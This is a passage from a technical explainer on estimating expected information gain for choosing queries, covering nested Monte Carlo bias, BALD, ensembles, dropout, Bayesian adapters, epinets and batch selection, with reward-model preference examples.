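The estimate takes roughly $N \times M$ evaluations. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, prove that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/N + 1/M^2$ when the function outside the inner average is smooth enough. The error falls fastest when $M$ grows with the square root of $N$. The typical error then falls with the cube root of the total number of evaluations, compared with the square root in ordinary Monte Carlo, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times the computation instead of 100 times.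 Holding $M$ fixed to save computation doesn't work, because the estimate then converges to the wrong value.

That number is too high. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. If $\hat p(y)$ is the estimate from step 2, which is correct on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(y)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\hat p(y)\big] = -\log \bar p(y).$$

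The formula for EIG contains this negative logarithm, so noise in the inner average raises the estimate. The split learner from the coin example has a true EIG of 0.53 bits. With $M = 1$, nested Monte Carlo gives 1.27 bits on average, which is above the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

A learner can avoid the nesting if there are few possible answers. It draws $N$ hypotheses once, averages their predictions for each answer, and puts the results into the third form of EIG, predictive entropy minus average entropy per hypothesis. Rainforth and colleagues show that the error then shrinks at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate. But the estimate is too low on average, because entropy is also concave and has a plus sign here. With two sampled hypotheses, the split learner's estimate averages only 0.27 bits, because half the time both samples are the same hypothesis and the estimate is zero.

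Some methods reduce the computation or the bias when listing is impossible. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Goda and colleagues that removes the bias. It starts from a rough nested estimate and adds the corrections that would come from repeatedly doubling $M$. There are infinitely many corrections, so the method computes one at random and scales it up according to how unlikely it was to be chosen. This restores the ordinary rate, although a single correction can take a lot of computation. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) saves model runs by reusing the hypotheses from step 1 in step 2, leaving out the one that produced the answer because including it would bias the estimate downwards. *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (2026) replaces random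 draws with more evenly spread points, because the outer average still limits the speed of earlier methods.

### Bounds from above and below

The downward bias from including the original hypothesis can also be useful. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, include it deliberately. The hypothesis that produced an answer tends to give that answer a high probability, so adding it to the inner average makes the average too large and the estimate of EIG too small. They call this prior contrastive estimation, because it contrasts the original hypothesis with others drawn from the learner's beliefs. For the split learner, the two versions close in on the true 0.53 bits from opposite sides:

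| Extra hypotheses drawn | Average estimate without the original (bits) | Average estimate with the original (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

With $L$ extra hypotheses, the lower bound can't exceed $\log(L+1)$, however informative the query is. The inner average has $L+1$ terms, one of which is $p_\theta(y)$, the answer's probability under the original hypothesis. The average is therefore at least $p_\theta(y)/(L+1)$, so the ratio in step 3 is at most $L+1$ and its logarithm is at most $\log(L+1)$. Intuitively, the bound measures how well the answer reveals which of the $L+1$ hypotheses produced it, and picking one item out of $L+1$ takes at most $\log(L+1)$ of information.

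The ceiling is not a problem for a yes-or-no query, because the answer carries at most one bit and one extra hypothesis already allows that much. It matters for long answers, where 1,000 samples allow just under 10 bits. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) finds that a closely related contrastive estimate levels off at its ceiling with high bias and low variance, so getting the same result from repeated calculations doesn't show that the result is right.

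Computing both the lower and upper bounds reveals the problem. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues computed them for the task of locating two hidden sources with 30 measurements. For random measurements, the bounds were 8.30 and 8.32 nats. For measurements chosen by their trained network, which gave much more information, the bounds were 10.9 and 12.4 nats.

Variational methods take a different approach to the inner average. Nested Monte Carlo estimates $\bar p(y)$ from scratch for every simulated answer, although similar answers usually have similar probabilities. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) instead trains an approximation $q(y)$ once and uses it for every answer. The costs of training and sampling then add instead of multiplying, which restores the ordinary Monte Carlo rate. Replacing $\bar p$ with $q$ in the formula gives

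$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\big[\log p_\theta(y) - \log q(y)\big] = \mathrm{EIG}(x) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

KL divergence is never negative, so this is an upper bound, which training can tighten by minimizing it. A second method trains a network to infer the hypothesis from the answer. Errors in that network lose information, so the result is a lower bound. Both methods converge to the wrong value if the approximation is too simple to match the true distribution. A hybrid uses the second network only to suggest which hypotheses to sample in step 2, so more sampling can remove the network's remaining error.

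| Method | Average error | Reaches the exact EIG with unlimited computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | Too high | Yes |
| Prior contrastive estimation | Too low | Yes |
| Trained approximation to the mixture | Too high | Only if it can match the mixture |
| Trained network from answers to hypotheses | Too low | Only if it can match the true beliefs |
| Nested Monte Carlo guided by that network | Too high | Yes |

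If a system asks a human whenever its estimate of the information gain exceeds a threshold, it would ask too often when the estimate is too high and too rarely when it is too low. Predicting which way the estimate will err assumes that the learner can sample from its true belief distribution, which a neural network can't do.

### How much a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that samples alone can't guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information, and therefore on the EIG. Suppose a method must return a number no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Given $N$ samples, where $N$ is at least 50, it will return at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is. A million samples can guarantee at most about 33 nats,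 or 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. A sample of $N$ texts with no repeats could come from an unlimited variety of texts, or from a list only some tens of times longer than $N^2$, since $N$ draws from such a list would probably contain no repeats either. A method that must be right in both cases cannot rule out the list, whose entropy is only a little above $2\ln N$. The result contradicts an earlier claim that the sample needed by MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information, grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to a misapplied inequality.

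This limit doesn't affect a single A-or-B preference, which can't convey more than 0.69 nats. It also applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, and a learner that can evaluate its hypotheses' predictions knows something about it. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) uses such knowledge to derive guaranteed bounds from signal-to-noise ratios, without nested sampling. The bounds are exact if the answer depends linearly on the unknowns and all uncertainty is Gaussian, but they loosen as the relationship becomes less linear, so they are probably loose for a deep network.

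### Why not measure the entropy of the weights?

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen suggested approximating EIG as the expected reduction in belief entropy, if there were a way to extract that entropy from a network. Even then, the entropy of a distribution over weights would be a poor thing to measure.

One problem is that different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 10<sup>158</sup>. If the learner's prior gives them all equal probability, they add about 525 bits to its belief entropy, and no answer can remove them. These bits cancel when the entropy after an answer is subtracted from the entropy before it, but only if both entropies are computed very accurately. An error of 1% in either one would be more than 5 bits, while the EIG of a yes-or-no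 query is at most 1 bit.

The other problem is that the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the scale used to express it. A weight that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0 bits, even though its value is uncertain. If the range is 0 to ½, the entropy is −1 bit. In units a thousand times smaller, the first range becomes 0 to 1,000 and the entropy is about 10 bits. A change of units shifts the entropy before and after an answer by the same amount, so the fall in entropy stays the same. A nonlinear change, such as taking the logarithm of the weight, can alter the fall caused by a particular answer, but it doesn't alter the expected fall, which is the EIG.

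The argument for a limit on HSIFAUH's queries assumed that entropy never falls below zero, so it also fails when entropy can be negative. Real computers store weights with finite precision, so a limit still exists, but it is too high to be of much use. A million 16-bit weights can hold up to 16 million bits of entropy, which would allow up to 1.6 billion queries at a threshold of 0.01 bits.

### Working from the answers

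The third form of EIG avoids both problems because it contains only the entropies of predicted answers. Two sets of weights that compute the same function make the same predictions, and changing the units of the weights doesn't change the predictions. For an A-or-B preference, each hypothesis gives one number, the probability of A. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a celebrity-guessing game. The question "Is this person European?" has a predictive entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to an average of 0.17 once the celebrity is known, so its EIG is 0.80 bits. The question of whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a predictive entropy of 0.89 bits, which falls only to 0.88 once the celebrity is known, so its EIG is about 0.01 bits.

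For language models, the choice of form affects the result as well as how hard it is to compute. The four forms of EIG are equal when the probabilities obey Bayes' rule, but a language model's predictions may not. If the model names a celebrity and then answers a question about that person, the pairs of celebrity and answer have different probabilities than if it answers first and then names someone. Choudhury and colleagues tested both orders, measuring uncertainty about the answers in one and about the hypotheses in the other. Measuring uncertainty about the answers did better in all 18 combinations of model and category. When GPT-4o guessed celebrities, it succeeded 86% of the time with this method and 55% with the other.

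The advantage of approximating the answers depends on their being simpler than the hypotheses. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* compared trained approximations of each. Approximating the answers made the mean squared error about 17 times smaller when inferring a person's preferences from responses to offers, but about four times larger on a problem with ten-dimensional answers and only two unknowns. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) works from the hypotheses instead, choosing experiments using probabilities that a language model states in words. This yielded about 2.5 times as much information as letting the best prompted model choose directly, although the leading methods tied on one of the three datasets.

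If the learner computes expected information gain from the answers, it doesn't need to know the probability of any particular set of weights, but it must still sample sets of weights from its belief distribution. This is infeasible for a large network, so practical systems sample from substitutes such as ensembles or dropout, which switches off random parts of one network.

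## How can a neural network approximate it?

The usual starting point is BALD, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions from the predictive entropy. Houlsby and colleagues first applied it to Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty at any input is roughly a bell curve. For a neural network, a handful of sampled networks replaces the bell curve.

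### BALD for one preference query

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write out the calculation for reward models that compare two clips of a robot's behaviour. It works the same way for two chatbot responses, A and B:

1. Take $K$ plausible reward models.
2. Score both responses with each model, and convert the two scores into a probability $p_k$ that the labeller prefers A. The usual conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, $p_k = e^{r_k(A)} / (e^{r_k(A)} + e^{r_k(B)})$, where $r_k$ is the score.
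3. Average the probabilities and calculate the entropy of the average.
4. Calculate the entropy of each probability separately and average the results.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.

Writing $h(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} = h\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k h(p_k).$$

Suppose five reward models score the two responses as follows:

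| Reward model | Score of A minus score of B | Probability of A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.722 |
| 4 | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.881 |
| 5 | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.469 |
| Average | | 0.61 | 0.566 |

A probability of 0.61 has an entropy of 0.965 bits, so the estimated EIG is 0.965 − 0.566 = 0.399 bits. For another pair of responses, the five models might give probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.65. The average is again 0.61, but the estimated EIG is only 0.004 bits, because all five models predict a similar split in people's preferences.

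BALD requires no retraining because it uses only the networks that the learner already has. Calculating EIG from belief entropy instead would mean updating the beliefs once for every possible answer to every candidate query, or 2,000 times for 1,000 A-or-B questions.

### Too few networks make the estimate too low

Even if the $K$ networks are independent draws from the learner's beliefs, BALD's estimate is too low on average, because sampling noise in the average prediction lowers its entropy.

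The estimate is always zero with one network, because the two terms in the formula are equal. With $K$ networks, it can't exceed $\log K$, the information needed to tell $K$ equally likely networks apart.

The split learner's true EIG is 0.53 bits, but an estimate from two draws averages half that. Five draws all agree one time in sixteen, and when they do, the estimate is zero.

| Networks drawn | Average estimate (bits) | Chance that all agree | Ceiling, log₂ K (bits) |
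|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 6% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.2% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.53 | practically 0 | 6.6 |

The estimate is too low by roughly $1/K$ of the true value, because the variance among $K$ draws is on average $(K-1)/K$ of the true variance. Multiplying the estimate by $K/(K-1)$ would remove most of the average error. This correction has no effect when all the draws agree, because the estimate is then zero.

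Complete agreement is more likely when the learner strongly favors one hypothesis. The learner that is 90% confident in one coin has an EIG of 0.21 bits, most of which comes from the hypothesis it considers unlikely. Five draws miss that hypothesis 59% of the time. If a hypothesis has a probability of only 1%, even 100 draws miss it 37% of the time. An ensemble that misses a hypothesis will keep missing it in every query until someone retrains the ensemble, so the error doesn't average out.

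Shin and colleagues tried ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 reward models on a simulated hopping robot. When they chose queries by information gain, the robot's final scores were 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129, respectively. They ran each size only three times, so these differences could easily be noise.

### Dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation

In the late 2010s, dropout was a popular way to get plausible networks. It began as a training aid that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, also left it on at prediction time, so that each pass uses a different random subset of the units. They treated each pass as a draw from the belief distribution. This takes one training run, plus one pass through the network for each draw.

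The justification for training with dropout is that it approximates the true beliefs by the closest distribution in a restricted family, as measured by KL divergence. The family is crude because it only lets weights be close to their learned values or to zero. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites later work that found the approximation can be very poor. One likely reason is that the designer usually fixes the share of units to switch off. If labellers supplied a hundred times as much data with the same pattern of answers, the true beliefs would narrow sharply, but the best weights for training with dropout would hardly change, so the spread between passes would stay about the same.

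An ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Shin and colleagues found that different starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set of reward models. An ensemble of $K$ networks needs $K$ times as much computation for training and prediction, and $K$ times as much storage, as one network. Osband and colleagues report that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer.

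Using an ensemble assumes that networks trained from random starts are a fair sample of the learner's beliefs. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) write in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that ensembles sample from the true posterior "in principle". That seems too strong, because training pushes every member towards the best fit it can find, whereas many draws from the posterior would fit slightly worse. The members may therefore agree too much.

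One remedy is to add the output of a different random network, called a prior network, to each member's output. Training never changes the prior networks. Where there are data, the trainable part of each member learns to compensate for its prior network's output. Elsewhere, training doesn't teach it to compensate, so the different prior networks make the members' predictions differ.

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, then fits a bell curve that is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where it stays flat. Weights are then drawn from that curve. This method assumes that the learner's beliefs about the weights have a single peak at the trained values, so it misses very different networks that fit the data equally well.

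The full calculation also tracks how each pair of weights interacts, which takes about a trillion numbers for a million weights. Practical versions simplify these interactions or treat only the last layer as uncertain. A last-layer version needs little compute because it runs the earlier layers once and reuses their output for every draw of the last layer's weights. However, it assumes the earlier layers already extract the right features from the input.

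### Uncertainty in a language model's adapters

Language models have billions of weights, so recent methods confine the uncertainty to a small addition. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune such models. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, the adapter:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. The width of $B$ is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

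The methods above all work on adapters. An ensemble of adapters shares one copy of the large model, but each adapter still needs its own training run. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to adapters at every layer. *BLoB* (2024) instead learns a mean and a variance for each weight in $A$ during fine-tuning, so it needs no separate step afterwards.

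*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to a finished adapter. As Samplawski and colleagues describe it, the method searches for the largest amount of noise that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. This is convenient, but the level of uncertainty then depends on the tolerance. A looser tolerance would produce larger EIG estimates from the same data, which would change how often a system with a fixed threshold defers.

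Work in 2026 has made these distributions more flexible or cheaper:

- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both matrices random and allows distributions that are not bell-shaped.
- *BaLoRA* (2026) keeps the average prediction equal to that of an ordinary adapter. Engineers can therefore merge the adapter into the original weights and make ordinary predictions at no extra cost.
- *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) moves the uncertainty from the adapter's weights to its rank, which leaves far fewer uncertain quantities.
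- *BaRA* (2026) criticizes earlier Bayesian adapters for generally fixing the rank in advance, whatever the input.

Samplawski and colleagues built a common test for several of these methods and drew ten samples for each method that needed sampling. For beliefs like the split learner's, an EIG estimate from ten independent samples would be about 9% too low on average.

Researchers usually judge these methods by calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a much simpler method that rescales a network's probabilities using a single number, was often competitive on the standard tests. But it still produces one network with one prediction, so its estimated EIG is always zero. Good calibration scores are therefore weak evidence that a method estimates EIG well. Their benchmark also included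 active learning, which tests the uncertainty estimates more directly.

All these methods freeze the original model's weights and treat them as certain, so they can represent uncertainty only about what the adapter learned in fine-tuning.

### Epistemic neural networks

Adapter methods still describe a distribution over weights, although BALD needs only a distribution over predictions. Osband and colleagues' epistemic neural networks produce a distribution over predictions directly. Such a network takes the ordinary input $x$ and a random input $z$, called the epistemic index. If the prediction for the same $x$ changes with $z$, the variation represents uncertainty that more data could resolve.

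*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an ordinary ensemble fits this description if $z$ is a random whole number from 1 to $K$ that selects one of the ensemble's $K$ members. Osband and colleagues prove that any distribution over a network's weights can be written as an epistemic network, but that some epistemic networks don't correspond to any distribution over the original network's weights.

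Their main example is the epinet, a small network attached to a large one. Its output is

$$f(x,z) = \text{base}(x) + \text{learned}(\phi(x),z) + \text{prior}(\phi(x),z),$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for features taken from inside the base network, such as its last hidden layer. The prior part has fixed random weights, like the prior networks used with ensembles. Training the epinet doesn't alter the features it receives, so engineers can add one to a model that has already been trained. The large network runs once for each input, and only the epinet runs again for each new $z$.

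Osband and colleagues test whether such a network can predict several answers together. Suppose a network gives a 50% chance that a person will call a drawing a rabbit and a 50% chance that they will call it a duck. If the drawing is truly ambiguous, learning one person's answer shouldn't change the prediction for the next person. If everyone would give the same answer but the network hasn't learned which, it should predict that the next person will repeat the first person's answer. The joint prediction for two people therefore distinguishes these cases, even though the prediction for one person is the same in both.

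On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, even though it had fewer parameters than two of those networks combined. Osband and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions. Accurate predictions of single answers can leave decisions no better than random guesses.

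### A reward model with 100 heads

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind use an epistemic network to decide which responses a labeller should compare. To build it, they removed the output layer from Gemma, a language model with nine billion weights, leaving a backbone that turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers. Small networks called heads convert those numbers into a reward.

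One head gives the best single estimate of the reward. An ensemble of 100 members is added alongside it. Each member sums the outputs of a prior network, which has two hidden layers of 256 units, and a trainable network, which has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

After each batch of answers, the team updates the reward model through the single-estimate head, then freezes the backbone and trains each of the 100 trainable networks separately on the same answers. The prior networks never change.

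To choose a query, the system works through these steps:

1. It generates 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. It runs the backbone once on each response, then applies all 100 ensemble members to the result.
3. For every pair, it calculates 100 probabilities that the labeller prefers one response to the other.
4. It picks the pair for which those probabilities have the highest variance.

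If the heads were separate models, step 2 would need 1,600 passes through a nine-billion-weight network instead of 16. The system asks about every prompt and chooses only which pair to show, so it doesn't need to compare its uncertainty with a threshold. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in place of human labellers. With this feedback, the method matched a conventional one that used about ten times as many answers.

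The variance in step 4 is not EIG, although Asghari and colleagues use it as a measure of how informative an answer will be. When the members disagree only slightly, the two are related by

$$\mathrm{EIG} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} \text{ nats}.$$

The denominator shrinks as the average probability approaches 0 or 1, so the same variance is worth more information there.

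Ranking queries by the variance of the ensemble's predictions instead of by EIG can change which query the system chooses. Suppose that for one pair, half of the ensemble members give A a probability of 60% and half give it 40%. The variance is 0.010 and the EIG is 0.03 bits. For another pair, half give A 15% and half give it 1%. The variance is only 0.005, but the EIG is 0.06 bits, because a vote for A would be strong evidence for the members that gave it 15%. A system that ranks by variance would show the labeller the first pair, although the expected information from an answer about the second is twice as large.

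Variance may still be the better guide to reward in a case like this. Learning which member is right would change the ranking in the first pair but not in the second, where all the members agree that B is the better response.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, with an ensemble of small networks on a frozen backbone. The mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions are used to calculate an upper and a lower bound on each response's reward. InfoMax, one of the selection rules the paper tests, picks the pair whose bounds leave the widest range of possible preference probabilities. The paper's own two rules instead pick pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because such pairs make good training data.

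Separate bounds on each response's score don't capture how the ensemble's scores vary together. Suppose two nearly identical responses have scores that range from −2 to 2 across the ensemble, but each member gives both responses the same score. Every member then gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, so the EIG is zero. InfoMax would combine the top of one range with the bottom of the other, get a probability range of 2% to 98%, and give the pair a high priority. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the preference within each member first.

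### Choosing a batch of queries

Retraining a large network after every answer is slow, so labellers usually answer queries in batches. The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the queries with the highest individual EIG. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, point out that this method double-counts information the queries share. When they added two slightly altered copies of every image to a dataset of handwritten digits, it did worse than picking images at random.

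Adding the EIGs of two tosses of the split learner's coin counts some information twice. Each toss has an EIG of 0.53 bits, so the sum is 1.06 bits, more than the learner's 1 bit of uncertainty. Together the two tosses have an EIG of 0.74 bits, because the second adds only 0.21. A question about an unrelated coin with an EIG of 0.3 bits would be a better second choice, but ranking the questions by individual EIG would put it last.

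BatchBALD scores the whole batch at once:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x_1,\dots,x_b) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,H(y_i\mid\theta).$$

The first term is the predictive entropy of all $b$ answers together. The second is a sum because the answers are independent once the right hypothesis is known. The algorithm starts with the query that has the highest EIG, then repeatedly adds the query that raises the joint score most. Because each addition brings diminishing returns, the algorithm achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible batch's score if it computes the scores exactly.

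The joint entropy is hard to compute because ten images with ten possible labels each have ten billion combinations of answers. Kirsch and colleagues list all the combinations for roughly the first four images in a batch and use 10,000 random combinations after that. Ten A-or-B preferences are much easier because they have only 1,024 combinations. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that needs less computation for large batches.

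All the queries in a batch also have to use the same sampled networks. With dropout, each sampled network has to switch off the same units for every image. Otherwise, the calculation can't account for how the answers are related.

The $\log K$ ceiling matters more for a batch than for a single preference. With ten sampled networks, the estimated information from a batch can't exceed 3.3 bits, however many queries it contains. Once the estimate nears that limit, further queries appear to add almost nothing, and sampling noise largely determines which one is chosen next. Kirsch and colleagues used ten samples in some tests and 100 in others, and they list noise in the estimates as a limitation.

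### Predicting pairs of answers

A network can estimate its epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble or dropout if it trains on pairs of answers. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to each training question and train the network to predict the first answer, then the second given the first. They compare seeing the first answer to a student peeking at someone else's, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material.

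Suppose a network can't tell a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time, and meets both equally often. It gives heads a 50% chance. After seeing one toss land heads, it should raise the probability of a second heads to 82%. For a coin it knows to be fair, the probability should stay at 50%. Johnson and colleagues convert this change into a variance,

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big],$$

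where $p(y \mid y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ after seeing $y$ once. Here it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is exactly the variance of a probability that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1.

They prove that this works in general if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated. $V$ is then the average squared difference between the predicted and true probability. Therefore, among cases with the same prediction and variance, the true probability is within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the prediction at least 95% of the time.

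The variance can nearly determine EIG. For a yes-or-no question, if the probability of a yes averages 0.5 with a variance of 0.16, EIG must be between 0.53 and 0.64 bits. It is 0.53 bits when the probability is either 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.64 bits when the probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Pairs can also reveal errors that an ensemble misses. If every network in the ensemble is too simple to fit some pattern in the data, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. Johnson and colleagues compared several methods on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its average squared error at 0.014, when it was actually 0.053. An epinet estimated 0.015 against an actual 0.071. The basic version of the pair method estimated 0.052 against an actual 0.068, which is still too low but much closer.

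However, the network may be unable to remove some of the uncertainty that pairs detect. A network that can't distinguish two kinds of coin won't learn to do so from further tosses, so its variance will stay high. High variance is therefore a good reason to defer to a human, but it is weak evidence that the network will learn from the answer.

Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to imitation, in a simulated crossing of a lake with one dangerous patch. The simulated human experts always knew where the patch was, but the network was given its location only half the time. A network that copied the experts would sometimes cross the patch when it wasn't given the location. Johnson and colleagues therefore rejected any path whose probability rose too much after the network was shown an expert choosing that same path. The network then took a longer, safe route around the lake.

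The method's main drawback is that it needs two answers to every training question, so a fixed labelling budget covers only half as many questions. The two answers must also be independent. If the same person answers twice from memory, the answers will match even on questions that divide people evenly, and the network will appear not to have learned something it has already learned.

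## Do these approximations notice what a network does not know?

A system that defers when its estimated EIG is high needs that estimate to rise on the inputs it would get wrong. Researchers first tested for something easier, a drop in a network's overall confidence when its data change.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on copies distorted in 16 ways, at five strengths each. They also trained networks to predict clicks on online adverts, then randomly replaced a growing share of the input values. Their measures included calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The table gives the median calibration error across the distorted datasets and the level that the worst quarter of them exceeded, both in percentage points.

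| Method | CIFAR-10 images: median | Worst quarter | ImageNet images: median | Worst quarter | Advert clicks: median | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

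Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean images, but calibration became much worse as the distortion grew. On the adverts, temperature scaling did worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on distorted images, but every method got worse with stronger distortion.

Another of their tests mixed DNA from ten familiar kinds of bacteria with DNA from 60 kinds that were absent from the training data. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. The classifiers could name only the familiar kinds, so every confident prediction about an unfamiliar kind was wrong and should have had low confidence.

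These tests measure total confidence, so they can't show whether a network distinguishes a question it hasn't learned to answer from one that has no settled answer.

### Scoring several answers together

Scoring answers one at a time misses the difference, as the coin learners show. The learner that is certain its coin is fair and the learner split between a 90% and a 10% bias toward heads both give heads a 50% chance, so they get the same score on any single toss. Suppose the coin has one of the two biases, and each learner must give a probability to a whole sequence of ten tosses. The usual score is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The certain learner's loss is 10 bits. The split learner's loss averages 5.7 bits, because it gives more probability to sequences in which the later tosses resemble the earlier ones.

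*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares methods on points in a plane labelled by randomly generated networks, so the true probability of each label is known. Each method trains on a sample of labels and then predicts new ones, either one or ten at a time. The error is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones.

| Method | Error on one label (nats) | Error on ten labels together (nats) |
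|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Slow sampling from the belief distribution | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Plain ensembles and dropout barely improved on a single network, which has no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Adding prior networks to the ensemble reduced its error in predicting ten labels together by a quarter. It made no difference to the error on single labels, so a conventional test, which scores labels one at a time, would not have shown the improvement. The sampling method performed best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

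Osband and colleagues also gave the methods a decision task that rewarded exploration. Success on it was closely related to the ten-label score but not significantly related to the single-label score. The problems were tiny, with only two input numbers, so plain ensembles may do relatively better elsewhere. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues found that joint predictions improved as they added ensemble members, but the epinet stayed far ahead. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the epinet also kept a large lead on shifted images.

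### Reward models that share a pretrained model

The members of these ensembles started from different random weights. Reward models for language usually start from a pretrained language model, and training several language models from scratch is expensive. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) therefore started every member from the same pretrained model. They gave each copy a new random final layer and trained it on a different random half of a dataset of human preferences between pairs of summaries.

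Checking the epistemic estimate requires the true probability that people prefer each summary, which a single vote doesn't reveal. Gleave and Irving therefore trained another model on the full set of human answers and used it as the labeller. They could then calculate how far the ensemble's prediction was from the labeller's probabilities, and compare this error with the variance among its members' predictions.

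Disagreement among the members was only weakly related to the ensemble's error. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's overall probabilities matched human answers well, so a calibration test alone would have made it look much better.

Even a perfect estimate would not reach a correlation of 1, because it predicts the average size of an error and a network can be right by luck. Still, 0.36 is low for a system that must decide when to ask. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough. The correlation rose by 0.11 when the number of members increased 14-fold, from 3 to 42. If each further 14-fold increase added the same amount, about 600 members would reach 0.47 and about 8,000 would reach 0.58.

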